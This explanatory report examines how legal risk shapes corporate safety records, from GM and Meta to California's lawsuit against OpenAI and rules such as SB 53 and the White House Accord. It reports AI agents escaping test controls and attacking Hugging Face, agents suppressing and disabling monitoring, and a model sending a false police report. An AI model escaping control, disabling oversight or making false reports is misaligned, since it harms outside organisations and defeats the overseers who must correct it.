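GM had already removed the word "stall" from a 2005 service bulletin before sending it to dealers and the federal safety regulator, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The first draft had warned that cars with the faulty switch could stall.

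Vague words can mislead colleagues as well as plaintiffs. "Does not perform to design" could describe a glove box that sticks or a switch that turns off the airbags. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, explains that GM had a review committee of engineers from across the vehicle who were supposed to recognise when a fault in one part affected another. Staff still took years to connect the switch with the airbags. A committee that reads about a "condition" has less reason to look for a danger, though nobody can know whether blunter wording would have helped staff make the connection sooner.

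Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Valukas called this belief an urban myth. If he was right, employees left safety discussions unrecorded even though no lawyer had told them to. A developer could have the same problem if it warns staff about lawsuits but never clearly tells them to write hazards down.

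The careful language did not protect GM. Its lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges that included concealing the defect from the regulator. The lawyers also had trouble speaking up. According to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, junior lawyers tend to rely on the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem.

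GM published the Valukas report even though its pages were marked as privileged, which it could do because a client can give up its own privilege. But in 2015 a federal judge let GM withhold the lawyers' interview notes, partly because the people suing GM could question the witnesses themselves. Without the notes, outsiders could not easily check how fairly the report had used the interviews. The Center for Auto Safety had already complained, in *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), that the report left out evidence that senior managers had regarded vehicle stalling as a safety defect, and had called the report in effect a defence against criminal charges.

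### Meta's researchers and lawyers

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children and virtual reality. The employees claimed that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of possible harm. According to the documents, Meta tightened its rules in 2021, soon after a former employee leaked its research on teenagers. The company suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

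Meta replied that the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. The approvals show that the research continued, but not whether lawyers changed what the researchers wrote. Lawyers can also have good reasons to step in, since privacy laws restrict what a company may record about young children.

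A month later, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled on related evidence in the city's lawsuit against Meta. She found that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce its legal risk. She held that the crime-fraud exception to privilege applied, so Meta could not withhold those communications on that basis. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, and said nobody had deleted any findings.

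If the employees' account is accurate, Meta concluded from the 2021 leak that keeping its research was dangerous. AI developers have had several reasons to draw a similar conclusion since July 2026, when their own incident reports became front-page news.

### Can the law protect a record without hiding the facts?

A US federal law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, protects hospitals' analysis of their mistakes. A hospital collects reports within a protected system and shares them with a patient safety organisation, an approved outside body that looks for patterns across hospitals. Courts generally can't order the hospital to hand over these reports or the analysis.

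The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or documents the hospital keeps for another purpose. An injured patient can therefore still use the record to prove that a nurse gave ten times the right dose. But the patient can't obtain the protected discussion in which staff worked out why, which may contain the best evidence that the hospital had seen the same mistake before. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court narrowed the protection further by ruling that it does not cover reports state law requires hospitals to keep. Under that approach, an AI developer could not use a similar privilege for any record that a safety law already requires.

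Aviation has weaker protection. A 1996 law bars the Federal Aviation Administration from disclosing safety information that airlines and pilots give it voluntarily if disclosure would discourage them from sharing more. The law doesn't clearly bind a court hearing a case against an airline. One federal judge protected pilots' voluntary reports to their airline after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to protect such reports after a 2006 crash in Kentucky.

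Companies have asked American courts for a broader privilege that would cover honest self-criticism in general. In 1970 a federal court protected a hospital's internal reviews of its care. Some judges later extended the idea to other organisations, but most have been reluctant. In Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let a cruise line withhold its routine safety reviews from an injured worker. It reasoned that companies already have good reasons to look for dangers, including avoiding lawsuits. California's courts have gone further and held that only the legislature can create a new privilege.

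The court's reasoning in Dowling assumes that lawsuits do more to encourage companies to search for hazards than to discourage them from recording what they find. GM's list of words suggests that this isn't always true. But a broad privilege would hurt victims. In the invented example, it would keep the record from the person suing and cut the developer's expected cost from $8 million to $2 million. The developer would no longer have a financial reason to avoid writing hazards down, but it would also have much less reason to fix them. The victim might still receive compensation, but could not prove that the developer had known and done nothing. The public would lose too, because lawsuits have revealed dangers that regulators missed.

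A narrower rule could protect near-miss reports that staff voluntarily send to a neutral body, along with discussion of what caused the near miss. Courts could still obtain test logs and records of known hazards, including the dates the company fixed them. Plaintiffs could use these to prove that a company had ignored a danger, but they could not read a jury an engineer's admission of a mistake from a protected report or discussion. Deciding which documents count as discussion would be difficult, and lawyers would have an incentive to include as many as possible.

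### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On August 3, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. Around the end of the month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which lets the state demand information before deciding whether to sue. The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

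California sued OpenAI on November 16. It claims that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems, and that this violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

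The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

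Much of the dispute is about records. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents when the state sued (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The total depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, and it includes incidents that were not successful attacks. The public doesn't know how serious the unreported ones were.

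The state says OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. It alleges that the company responded to the subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. None of these would show what staff knew beforehand, which an internal hazard record would reveal. The complaint does not rule out that OpenAI had a valid reason to withhold more, such as privilege or a disagreement about how much the state could demand.

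OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

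#### Poor control or candour?

As written, the lawsuit targets poor control and misleading promises. The state would have little to complain about if a developer's agents stayed within their permitted limits, however many hazards its engineers had recorded. The state also objects to OpenAI's silence about most of the 80 incidents, so it is not asking companies to keep quiet.

But some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a report it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers need to know about both, but a cautious lawyer at a rival company could read the complaint and advise against publishing such findings.

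Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month, and the lawsuit raises the same problem. Their Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court order instead of damages. Anthropic had found its earlier intrusions only by searching its old test runs, and a developer that never searched would have had less to disclose.

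The penalties could encourage or discourage records, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*), and it names two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

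That is trivial for OpenAI, but it would still attach a penalty to every incident the company recorded. If the court instead counted each customer who had read a misleading promise, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. Under that method, OpenAI would be penalized for the promise, and keeping an honest record would not increase the penalty. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to the company's practices. Either could matter more than the penalties.

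The lawsuit could therefore deter candid record-keeping as well as poor hazard control, though not equally. The alleged violations are poor control and misleading promises, and candid records are only part of the evidence for them. A court could reduce the harm to honest reporting by treating a hazard that OpenAI recorded and tried to fix much more leniently than one it recorded and ignored. Until a court does so, developers can only guess how their records will be treated.

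### Which rules require a record?

The process-safety rule requires American chemical plants to write a hazard analysis, so their lawyers can't advise against it, but the rules for frontier AI are looser.

| Source | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law, in force | A description of the developer's own approach, which it must then follow |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | A structured process, assigned responsibilities and, in most cases, outside evaluation |
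| New York's RAISE Act | State law from January 1, 2027 | A description, much like California's |
| Illinois's audit law | State law | An audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. It must also describe how they use outside assessors and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law doesn't require a review board, an audit or a particular method for finding hazards. A developer could comply by describing workshops, as long as it held them.

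Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state exempts both from public-records requests, so a developer can report an incident without immediately telling its competitors. Each violation of the law can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

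SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague, because they write the framework themselves and can then face penalties for not following it. A company that skips an STPA before a training run breaks the law if its framework promised one before every run, but probably doesn't if the framework promised "appropriate structured processes". If the law named a minimum method, a developer could no longer lower its legal risk by promising less.

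New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. The amended act also mainly requires a description, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

#### The European Union

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring structured hazard identification. Developers that sign it agree to use a structured process to identify large-scale risks. They must always consider four: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks and develop scenarios for how each could happen. The code doesn't specify HAZOP, STPA or any other method.

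The chapter also requires developers to say who oversees these risks, who manages them and who checks the work. The overseer can be a committee of the board, but the code does not give it a veto. Under the rules on risk culture, staff should be able to challenge decisions, and one suggested sign of success is that staff say in surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Meta refused to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce the same kinds of risk.

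#### Audits and the White House Accord

Illinois's law adds an audit to the duties that states place on developers. An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, a company that promised very little can still pass by keeping its promises.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

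- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could confirm that every monitor works as intended without asking whether the company had overlooked a hazard that none of them covers. The four commitments also don't mention giving the board committee the power to stop a model.

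Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies agreed to develop standards together, and that the Accord doesn't set a single testing method or provide a government-appointed auditor. The companies acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

CNA (2026) reports that the White House announced deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. A company can sign a contract with an auditor within the four weeks before the first deadline, but that is hardly enough time for the auditor to learn how a frontier developer works.

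A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. California's first claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, so a company that advertises its compliance with the Accord and then ignores it might face a similar claim. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI also has a duty to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. It accepted this duty in a binding agreement it signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

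### Sharing records with competitors

Developers could avoid one another's mistakes by exchanging hazard records. Doing so carries much less risk under competition law than agreeing to delay their products. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise competition concerns.

A description of how an agent escaped from a test environment closely resembles a warning about a cyber threat, so developers probably have more freedom to share such descriptions than a cautious lawyer would suggest. But a plaintiff could obtain these descriptions in discovery. If a developer received one from a rival and did nothing, the plaintiff could use it as dated evidence of what the developer knew.
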